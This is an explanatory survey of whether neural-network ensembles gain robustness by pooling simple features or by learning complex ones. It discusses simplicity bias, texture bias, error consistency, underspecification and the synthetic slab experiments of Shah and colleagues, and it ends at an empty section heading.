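# Do ensembles of neural networks become robust by combining simple features or by learning complex ones?

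## What an ensemble averages, and what counts as a simple feature

An ensemble is a group of predictive models that together give one answer. With neural networks, the usual method is to train the same network several times on the same data and average the outputs. The average tends to be more accurate than a typical single network, often even on pictures that look unlike the training pictures. Researchers disagree about why. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, suggested that the average pools several simple, imperfect cues such as colour and texture, while still ignoring complex cues such as shape. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the meanings of "simple", "ignoring" and "robust", which researchers use loosely.

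### The average itself

Take a network that sorts pictures into classes. For a picture x it outputs one probability per class, say 0.7 for cow, 0.2 for camel and 0.1 for dog. Write fᵢ(x) for the list of probabilities from network number i. With M networks the ensemble's output is

f̄(x) = (1/M) · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)]

and its answer is the class with the highest average probability. In a vanilla ensemble the M networks, called members, share one architecture, one training set and one training method. Only the seed differs: the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, built theirs this way, training five copies of each architecture and averaging four of the five at a time.

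Older ensembles often trained each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Neural networks seem not to need this. In the experiments of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), random starting weights and a shuffled data order gave enough variety, so every member could train on all the data. However, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that such members differ only through the randomness of training, so they do not show how the predictions would have changed with a different dataset. For example, if nearly all the cows happened to be photographed on grass, every member trains on the same unrepresentative photos.

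On some measures, an ensemble is guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average. Abe and colleagues show this for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The ensemble's score is better than the members' mean score by the variance of their predictions, so averaging members that all agree gains nothing. Accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two classes and three members give the right one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two of the three members are right, but the average is 0.4, so the ensemble is wrong. Ensembles usually raise accuracy in practice, and that observation needs an explanation.

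### Features, shortcuts and noise

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example that we will use throughout. A network must tell camels, cows and dogs apart. In the training pictures, camels stand on sand, cows on grass and dogs on a floor. Camels have brown fur, cows have dotted fur and dogs have black fur. Each animal also has its own outline. A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label. Background, fur and outline are all features, and any one of them is enough to identify the animal in this training set.

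A new photo then shows a brown dog on a lawn. The background now suggests a cow and the fur a camel, and only the outline still suggests a dog. Background and fur are shortcuts, which many papers call "spurious features". They predict the label in training but may stop doing so on new data. The outline is a stable feature, one whose relation to the label holds on new data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a way to tell the two apart. If 80% of cows stand on green pasture in pictures from one country and 90% do in pictures from another, the link between grass and cows varies by place, and a classifier that must work in a third country should not rely on it.

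A noisy feature predicts the label in only some cases. Whether a feature is noisy is separate from whether it is a shortcut. Grass predicted the label perfectly in the training pictures above but was still a shortcut. Horns are noisy because many cows have none, but they are not a shortcut, since a horned animal in this set is a cow whatever country it is in.

### Simple and complex

Shah and colleagues use the example of telling swans from bears. A classifier that looks only at colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. One that looks at shape could get almost all of them right, but it needs a much more complicated boundary between the two classes. To define "complicated" exactly, they consider a single measurement on a number line. One cut is enough if all examples of one class lie to the left of zero and all examples of the other to the right, while classes that alternate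 in five bands take four cuts. The complexity of a feature is the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. By this definition, a simple feature can be noisy. If a tenth of the points are scattered at random around the single cut, the best possible accuracy falls to 95%, but one cut still achieves it.

Nobody can count the linear pieces in a feature like the outline of a cow, so people apply the definition to photographs by analogy, treating colour and texture as simple and shape as complex. The analogy is less reliable than it looks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, define a feature's difficulty by the smallest network that can extract it. They also made artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and measured how well each could be read off the inner layers of an untrained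 network. Colour could be read off best, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, so texture was the hard cue in these images, although the analogy treats it as simple.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in photographs in turn and found that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, depend mostly on local shape. It is unclear whether a local shape, such as the curve of a horn, counts as simple or complex. Fel (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, scored features by how much computation it takes to extract them and found a continuous range of complexity inside one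 ordinary network. The more complex features tended to matter less. There is no agreed measure of complexity, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses another, based on the higher derivatives of the function that the network computes.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive features. Shortcuts can be complex as well as simple, and in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of handwritten digits that contains both kinds. The digit's colour is a simple shortcut, and its shape is the stable feature. A watermark in the last column of pixels is a complex shortcut, because a network has to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns to use it.

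Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression: the preferred rule is the one with the smallest total of

L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. To take invented figures, let a colour rule cost 100 bits and waste 0.5 per example, and let a shape rule cost 1,100 bits and waste 0.1. With 1,000 examples colour wins, 600 bits to 1,200. With 5,000 examples shape wins, 1,600 to 2,600. The switch comes at 2,500. By the same arithmetic still more data can make the watermark worth memorising, and the network then drifts away from the stable feature again. Which feature a network prefers therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the features.

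### Three things people call robustness

In papers on ensembles, robustness often means accuracy on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training set. Abe and colleagues test on new images that other researchers collected by following the original dataset's procedure, on images of the same classes from another source, and on images with artificial blur or fog. A network that does better on ordinary test images usually does better on these too, so they also examine effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. An ensemble can improve accuracy on shifted images without having any effective robustness.

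Accuracy on examples where a shortcut misleads is a harsher test. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images and contradicts it in 240. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on the other 240. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, which would be zero for this classifier.

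Another kind of robustness is resistance to adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause an error. Shah and colleagues measure it by counting a picture as correct only if no change below a set size can flip the prediction. A classifier that resists these changes may not be robust in other ways. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small changes became easier to fool in the opposite way, by altering what the picture shows without changing the prediction.

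### When averaging helps

Suppose each member's error has variance s² and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each of size r·s², divided by M². That simplifies to

s² · (r + (1 − r)/M)

This is a textbook result, which *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) credits to Hastie and colleagues. With ten members, the variance falls to 0.1 s² if r = 0, but only to (0.8 + 0.02) s² = 0.82 s² if r = 0.8. Adding ninety more members in the second case would only reduce it to 0.802 s², because the variance cannot fall below r·s² however many networks one trains. For models that share a training set and differ in seed, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) interprets r as an indication of how much the randomness in training affects the predictions. When r is near 1, a new seed gives nearly the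 same predictions.

And the formula covers only the part of the error that changes from seed to seed. There is also bias, the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all possible seeds. In the decomposition that Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use for squared error, the expected error of an average is

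bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance

and the bias of the average is the same as the bias of one member. If all ten members recognise cows by grass, all ten call the dog on the lawn a cow, and so does their average. If five rely on grass and five on fur, a black dog on the lawn misleads only the first five, and averaging has something to work with.

Ramé and colleagues link the benefit of averaging to the kind of distribution shift. Averaging helps when the new pictures only look different, because this kind of shift increases variance. But it does little when the relation between feature and label changes, as it does when a shortcut misleads, because then bias grows. Their method averages the networks' weights, which needs an extra correction term, and the link to variance rests on idealised assumptions about very wide networks. The limited effect of averaging on bias follows from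 taking a mean and needs neither the correction term nor these assumptions.

### Ignoring a feature, and learning it without using it

"Invariant" has two nearly opposite uses in this literature. Arjovsky and colleagues call a relation invariant when it stays the same from place to place, so a classifier ought to exploit it. Shah and colleagues call a network invariant to a feature when changing the feature doesn't affect the output. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) formalizes this second sense, defining a model g as invariant to a transformation t if g(t(x)) = g(x) for every input x. Such invariance is useful if t shifts the cow slightly to the left, but it is a defect if t swaps the cow for a camel. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this defect in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, producing images with quite different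 content to which a network assigned identical probabilities over 1,000 classes. When a network has the flaw of being invariant to an invariant feature, it is clearer to say that it ignores a stable feature.

Shah and colleagues check for this with a randomisation test. They scramble one feature across examples and measure how far accuracy falls. For example, each picture might keep its background and fur but get the outline from another picture. If the two classes are equally common and accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended entirely on the scrambled feature. If neither accuracy nor the raw scores change, the network ignored it.

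A randomisation test measures whether a network uses a feature, so it can support the claim that the network ignores a bird's outline but not the claim that it never learned the outline. Hermann and Lampinen measure what a network has learned by freezing it after training and fitting a single linear layer to recover a feature from its inner activations. A feature may be easy to decode this way and still have little influence on the network's answer. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the final layer, which can put heavy weight on the background even when the layers beneath it carry good information about the bird.

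### Four separate questions

Hermann and Lampinen also found that internal representations vary less between training runs when features are easy than when they are hard. This is slightly at odds with the suggestion of Shah and colleagues. If every seed leads to the same simple feature, r is high and averaging has little effect. The suggestion therefore requires several features to be about equally simple, and different seeds to lead to different ones or to different mixtures of them. It combines four questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

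1. Do members use different features? Disagreement between their predictions is only a hint, because two networks can use the same feature and draw the boundary in slightly different places.
2. Are those features all simple? This needs a measure of complexity, and in photographs the answer may change with the measure.
3. Does the ensemble still ignore complex features? A randomisation test on the ensemble can settle this where researchers control the features. Decoding cannot, since it detects what members have learned whether or not they use it.
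4. Does this explain the gain in robustness? Even if members do use different simple features, the gain might come from averaging out ordinary seed-to-seed noise in how they use them. The answer could also differ between blurred photographs and a dataset like Waterbirds.

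## 2017–2020: Networks from different seeds disagree, yet share a reliance on texture

By 2020 researchers had good evidence that image classifiers trained from different seeds gave different answers on many images, and this variety seemed to explain why averaging them helped. They also had good evidence that networks of every common design seemed to recognise objects mainly by texture and made many of the same mistakes. The suggestion of Shah and colleagues offers one way to reconcile these findings, since ensemble members could differ in which simple cues they use while none of them makes much use of shape.

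### Deep ensembles and distorted images

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). They wanted reliable confidence estimates and were not particularly interested in which features the networks used. Their method trains each network with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, optionally adds adversarially altered examples, and averages the predictions of about five networks. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first few networks.

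Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median over the distorted versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and lower is better in every row. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network, with different random units switched off for each.

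| | One network | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the distorted images. To check whether size alone explained this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but it did no better under medium or heavy distortion. However, a Bayesian method did better than ensembles on shifted images of handwritten digits, and dropout had a better Brier score on advertising data once the shift became severe.

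Blur and noise change how a picture looks, but a blurred cow still has a cow's outline. Ramé and colleagues later expected averaging to help with this kind of shift. The comparison therefore gave strong evidence that ensembles perform better on degraded images, but almost none about photographs in which a shortcut points to the wrong class.

### The loss-landscape explanation

We can picture a network with a million weights as a point in a million-dimensional space. Each point has a loss, roughly the network's average error on the training data. Training starts at a random point and moves toward points with lower loss. Different starts lead to different points, but the networks there may still behave the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

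Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They defined the disagreement between two networks as

d = (number of test images on which the predicted classes differ) / (number of test images)

Less accurate networks can disagree more, so for some comparisons they divided d by the error rate. They then measured disagreement among snapshots from a single training run, and among variants made by altering one trained network's weights. In both cases the predictions stayed similar, even when the weights had changed a lot. Networks from different seeds were about equally accurate but disagreed much more. The gap was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks. Differences in starting weights caused more disagreement than differences in data order, although both mattered.

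Fort and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of digits, which belonged to none of the classes the networks had learned. They measured how far five sets of predicted probabilities spread around their average, where zero means all five are identical. The spread was 0.384 for separate seeds, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for one way of varying the weights around a single solution.

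Fort and colleagues used this to explain why deep ensembles work. Averaging helps when the members are accurate and their errors are not too closely correlated. Many Bayesian methods have a stronger theoretical basis, but they explore only the neighbourhood of one solution and so average near-copies of one network. Training from new seeds reaches solutions that are equally good but make different predictions. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still gives this explanation and describes the solutions as separated by barriers of high loss. Those barriers lie along the straight line between two solutions. Fort and colleagues also traced curved paths on which the loss stays low throughout while the predictions change, so the important difference between solutions is in their predictions, not the barrier.

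How much variety is that, though? They also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. For accuracies a and b and C classes, the answer is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two networks that are 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.009, or about 19% of images, if their mistakes were independent. The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the last covers images that both get wrong but label differently. Real networks from different seeds disagreed less than independent mistakes would predict, so they shared some of their mistakes.

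### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The networks may share a reliance on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested for this with 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories, each combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. For example, a style-transfer algorithm took a photograph of a cat on a white background and a picture of elephant skin, then repainted the cat so that its local patterns resembled the skin but its contours remained. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had already classified the original cat correctly.

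The score, usually called shape bias, is

shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

and it leaves out answers that match neither cue. People scored 95.9%. Of the four networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Relying on texture seems to work well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an outline, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture does not require a network to rely on texture, since a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs made 81% of its decisions by shape.

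Standard networks still rely mostly on texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks such as ResNet-50 follow texture in 70–80% of their decisions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture on a small-image version of the test, while encoders trained with guidance from language moved clearly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) achieved shape-based recognition with a training regime modelled on how human vision develops. The preference for texture is therefore common but not inevitable, and these results on fairly small classifiers may not carry over to the largest current models.

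The score itself is also open to doubt. It is a ratio, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that a ratio hides how well a model uses either cue. Suppose one network follows shape on 20 images out of 100 and texture on 80, while another follows shape on 2, texture on 8, and matches neither on the other 90. Both score 20%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the conflicting texture from just the background, without changing the networks, raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted images did. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, local shape mattered more than texture. The cue-conflict test is good evidence that networks weigh the overall outline much less than people do. It is weaker evidence that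 they use texture instead, and it cannot show that they ignore shape, because a network may use shape whenever texture doesn't contradict it.

### Different networks, the same mistakes

If networks rely on the same cues, they should tend to fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with a statistic called error consistency. Two networks that are both highly accurate will agree on most images whatever they look at, so the measure has to discount agreement by chance. Let p and q be the two accuracies. If the errors were independent, the networks would be both right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

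c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With c_obs for the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both networks fail on exactly the same images.

For example, suppose two networks each get 80 of 100 images right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If both are right on 76 images, both are wrong on 16, and each is wrong alone on 4, then c_obs is 0.92 and κ = 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. When two networks are equally accurate, as here, κ equals the correlation between their patterns of right and wrong answers, so it plays much the same role as r in the variance formula. κ does not depend on which wrong answer a network gives, so if one network calls the cow a camel and the other calls it a dog, that still counts as agreement.

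Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper designs. On cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes, the networks were more consistent with one another than the people were. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On cue-conflict images, where the researchers counted the shape category as correct, the average κ between people was 0.331. ResNet-50's κ was 0.068 with people but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system.

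On cue-conflict images and line drawings, people made few of the same errors as the networks. The networks therefore probably had a common way of going wrong, rather than just failing on images that are hard for anyone. Geirhos and colleagues remarked that ensembles of such networks might be less effective than one would hope. They also pointed out that similar errors do not prove that two networks use the same features, since different strategies can produce the same answers. The networks could also make some use of shape. ResNet-50 recognised 54% of the silhouettes, which have no texture, while people averaged 75% and guessing among the 16 categories would give about 6%.

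Their study compared architectures, not seeds. The best figures for seeds come from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16.0% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 42% by the formula of Fort and colleagues, and on 37% even if two wrong networks always chose the same wrong class. Networks from different seeds can therefore vary in their predictions and still share many mistakes.

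### Equal on the test set, unequal elsewhere

The same 50 networks differed more on shifted images. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where accuracy averaged only 19.7%. A network's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions, pairs of networks disagreed on 50.9% of images, against 24.5% for ordinary images of the same classes. Part of that increase is due to lower accuracy on ObjectNet, about 26%, because two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that the networks' accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain, so some seeds did produce better networks than others.

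A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ elsewhere. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, the shortcut helps so much on the training data that every network learns it. This difference matters for ensembles because averaging can cancel only the defects that vary from seed to seed.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found both shared and varying defects among 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They trained each copy further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. The copies behaved very similarly on ordinary test sentences, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of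 the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only compares words will predict that it does. Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. No copy scored above 4% on passives, such as judging whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". The seed made a large difference on swaps but almost none on passives, so averaging all 100 copies would not have helped on passives.

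### What disagreement leaves open

These results don't establish that different seeds learn different features. D'Amour and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that networks with identical training can "encode distinct shortcuts", but their most direct evidence is again from language, where copies of BERT relied to different degrees on stereotypes about gender. For photographs, they measured accuracy and disagreement, which don't identify the features a network uses.

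Two networks can disagree even when they use the same feature. Suppose both classify animals by fur alone, but one calls an animal a cow even if its spots are faint, and the other does so only if they are bold. They will disagree about a faintly spotted cow, and averaging them may well correct a mistake. Networks that use different features can also agree. For example, one that uses grass and one that uses the outline will agree on every ordinary photograph of a cow in a field.

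The hundred BERT models are the best evidence that networks trained from different seeds can differ in the kind of feature they use. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of them used syntax while others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words, and Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. If so, changing the seed did change which feature a model relied on, and some models used the more complex one, which counts against the idea that every ensemble member must rely on simple features. However, all the models started from the same pre-trained weights, which may already have contained a good deal of syntax, whereas an image classifier trained from scratch starts from random weights.

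Research on images had not combined the two lines of work. Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture but tested only one copy of each network, while Fort and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies without separating the features. None of them measured which features the average of several copies used.

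## June 2020: The controlled experiments behind the claim

Measuring which features an ensemble uses is hard with photographs, because nobody can replace a cow's outline with another and leave the rest of the picture exactly as it was. In June 2020, Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by creating data in which each feature is a separate number. They could scramble any feature without changing the others, and they knew beforehand how complicated a decision boundary each feature needed.

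### Features built to order

A "block" here is a rule for placing examples on a number line. In a linear block, the positive examples are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate in k bands with gaps between them, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A 7-slab is more complex than a 5-slab, and a 5-slab more complex than a linear block, as measured by the number of linear pieces. Each block predicts the label perfectly on its own.

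A noisy linear block doesn't. A share 1 − p of its examples follows the linear block, and the remaining share p falls at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the class. Inside that narrow strip the position carries no information about the label, so any rule gets half of those examples right. The best possible accuracy is

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

which is 95% for p = 0.1 and 75% for p = 0.5. (The appendix prints the formula for this block with the two probabilities swapped. Taken literally, it would cap accuracy at 55% for p = 0.1, where the networks in fact scored about 95%. For p = 0.5 the swap makes no difference.)

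Each synthetic example is a list of numbers, usually 50, each generated by one block. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so no single network input corresponded to a single feature. In the dataset names, L stands for linear and MS for multiple slabs.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5, LMS-7 | One linear block | Many 5-slabs or 7-slabs |
| Noisy LMS-7 | One noisy linear block | Many 7-slabs, without noise |
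| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab | Many 7-slabs |
| MS-5 | All features are 5-slabs | None |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A handwritten digit | A small photograph |

MNIST-CIFAR applies the same idea to images. Each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles. According to *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), this dataset has become the standard test for simplicity bias.

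### One network ignores 249 features

For the randomisation test, Shah and colleagues replaced the feature's value in each example with the value from another example drawn at random. They then measured the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC is 1.0 if the network scores every positive example above every negative one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on LMS-5 or MS-(5,7), scrambling the single simplest feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. Scrambling the complex features also barely changed the raw scores. This is stronger evidence than the AUC alone, because a network that made slight use of those features would have become less confident even if it still ranked the examples correctly. When the data had one linear feature and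 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear one.

Four standard image networks behaved the same way on MNIST-CIFAR. Their AUC stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled but fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were scrambled, across three choices of digits and objects. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from. On the synthetic data, networks also reached 100% using the slabs once the simple feature was gone.

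Shah and colleagues tried to break the pattern by changing the optimiser, the activation function, the regularisation and the scale of the starting weights, but none of these changes broke it. The values of the starting weights did make a difference. They took a network that already classified by 7-slabs, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. The network switched entirely to the linear feature if the blend was at least half random, but still relied partly on the slabs if the blend was mostly the old network. Even with no random weights in the blend, the network also learned to use the linear feature.

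The failure therefore seems to come from ordinary training from random weights rather than from a limit on what the networks can represent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) supports this reading. Yunis trained networks on the same digit-and-photograph task in rounds, and information about the photographs was much easier to read from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks.

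If every member of an ensemble ignores the slabs, scrambling them changes no member's output and so cannot change the average. The members also share vulnerabilities. Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that, added to every input, would flip as many predictions as possible. On LMS-5, 99.6% of the change they found was in the linear feature, and networks of different designs were vulnerable to essentially the same change.

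### Why training prefers the linear feature

Theorem 1 of the paper proves the preference for a stripped-down dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first number in each example equals y, so it is a linear feature. The second is a 3-slab: it is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for positive ones. The other d − 2 numbers are pure noise. The network has one hidden layer,

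f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

where j runs over the hidden units and i over the inputs. Training changes only the first-layer weights w, while the output weights v stay fixed at their random starting values. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which pushes equally hard on every example until its score reaches the target of 1 and then stops.

At each step, a weight changes in proportion to the average of label times input over the examples that activate its hidden unit. For the linear feature, that product is always +1, so the weight grows by the same amount at each step. For the slab, positive examples at +1 increase the weight, those at −1 decrease it by almost as much, and negative examples contribute nothing, so the weight stays close to its small starting value. After a fixed number of steps, the linear weight is larger than the slab weight by a factor of roughly √d, and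 the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. By then the scores have nearly reached the target, so little loss remains to change the slab weight.

The theorem covers only shallow networks, a perfect linear feature, and data with far more dimensions than the 50 in the experiments. It explains how gradient descent can produce the bias, but gradients may not be the whole cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites findings that optimisers that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions. One explanation is that simple solutions occupy vastly more of the space of possible weights.

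Later proofs removed some of the restrictions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) allowed any number of features with almost any distribution, provided that the features are independent within each class and that a straight cut separates the classes for exactly one of them. An infinitely wide network whose training converges then relies on that feature alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) dropped the requirement that a straight cut can separate the classes. If the starting weights are small enough, the hidden units that matter line up along a few directions early in training, and adding units doesn't add directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the bias grows stronger late in training, so a network may use a wider range of features halfway through than at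 the end.

### When the simple feature is the worse one

When a simple feature predicts the label perfectly, a network gains no accuracy by learning another. Shah and colleagues therefore trained single networks on noisy LMS-7 with p = 0.1, where the linear feature allows 95% accuracy and each 7-slab feature allows 100%. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes and kept the best. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling the linear feature reduced it to about 50%.

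Accuracy on the training examples was higher, ranging from 98.4% to 99.9%. No rule based on the linear feature alone could be that accurate, so the networks must have memorised most of the noisy examples one by one, even though any of the 49 slabs would have classified all of them correctly. The 40,000 training examples were enough for the same networks to learn the slabs almost perfectly when the linear feature was absent.

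A simple feature can fail, as colour does on polar bears, but on these data such failures did not drive the network towards a more complex feature.

### Ensembles of five and ten

The ensemble experiment is in an appendix and much smaller than the work on single networks. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on two synthetic datasets, MS-5 and noisy LMS-7, this time with p = 0.5. They chose training set sizes that made the ensemble members overfit, so that they did worse on new examples than on the training examples but still well above chance. The last two columns of the table follow from how the data were made.

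| | One network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | Limit using one of the simplest features | Limit using any feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-5 | About 75% | About 90% | About 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy LMS-7, p = 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

All features in MS-5 are equally simple, and ensemble members trained from different seeds relied on different slabs. This is direct evidence that the seed can determine which feature a network uses, which earlier work on photographs had only suggested. The ensemble used all the slabs its members had learned, and its accuracy rose by about 15 points with five members and 20 with ten.

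On noisy LMS-7, every member relied on the noisy linear feature, and ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%, the highest accuracy that feature alone allows (1 − 0.5/2). Out of 100 new examples, about 50 lie outside the noisy strip, and the members classify them correctly. The other 50 lie inside it, and any rule based on the linear feature gets about 25 of them right by chance. Averaging could not have raised accuracy unless some members had used the slabs, so the lack of improvement is good evidence that the ensemble did not use them. The members also misclassified the same examples, which indicates that they had learned nearly the same boundary.

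It is less clear what caused the gain on MS-5. The slabs contain no noise, so a network that had learned just one of them properly would have scored 100%. Members scored 75% because they had too few examples, and averaging can remove such errors even if all members use the same feature. Shah and colleagues credit the gain both to pooling the slabs and to "averaging out overfitting". Measuring an ensemble's gain on data with a single slab could separate the two effects, but they report no such comparison.

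If five members are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With ten members, and a coin toss to settle ties, it is right 95.1% of the time. The ensembles averaged outputs instead of voting, but their accuracy almost matched these figures, so the members' errors were probably close to independent. This is more consistent with members using different slabs than with all of them misjudging the same one, since errors on a shared feature and training set would tend to overlap.

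### From slabs to colour, texture and shape

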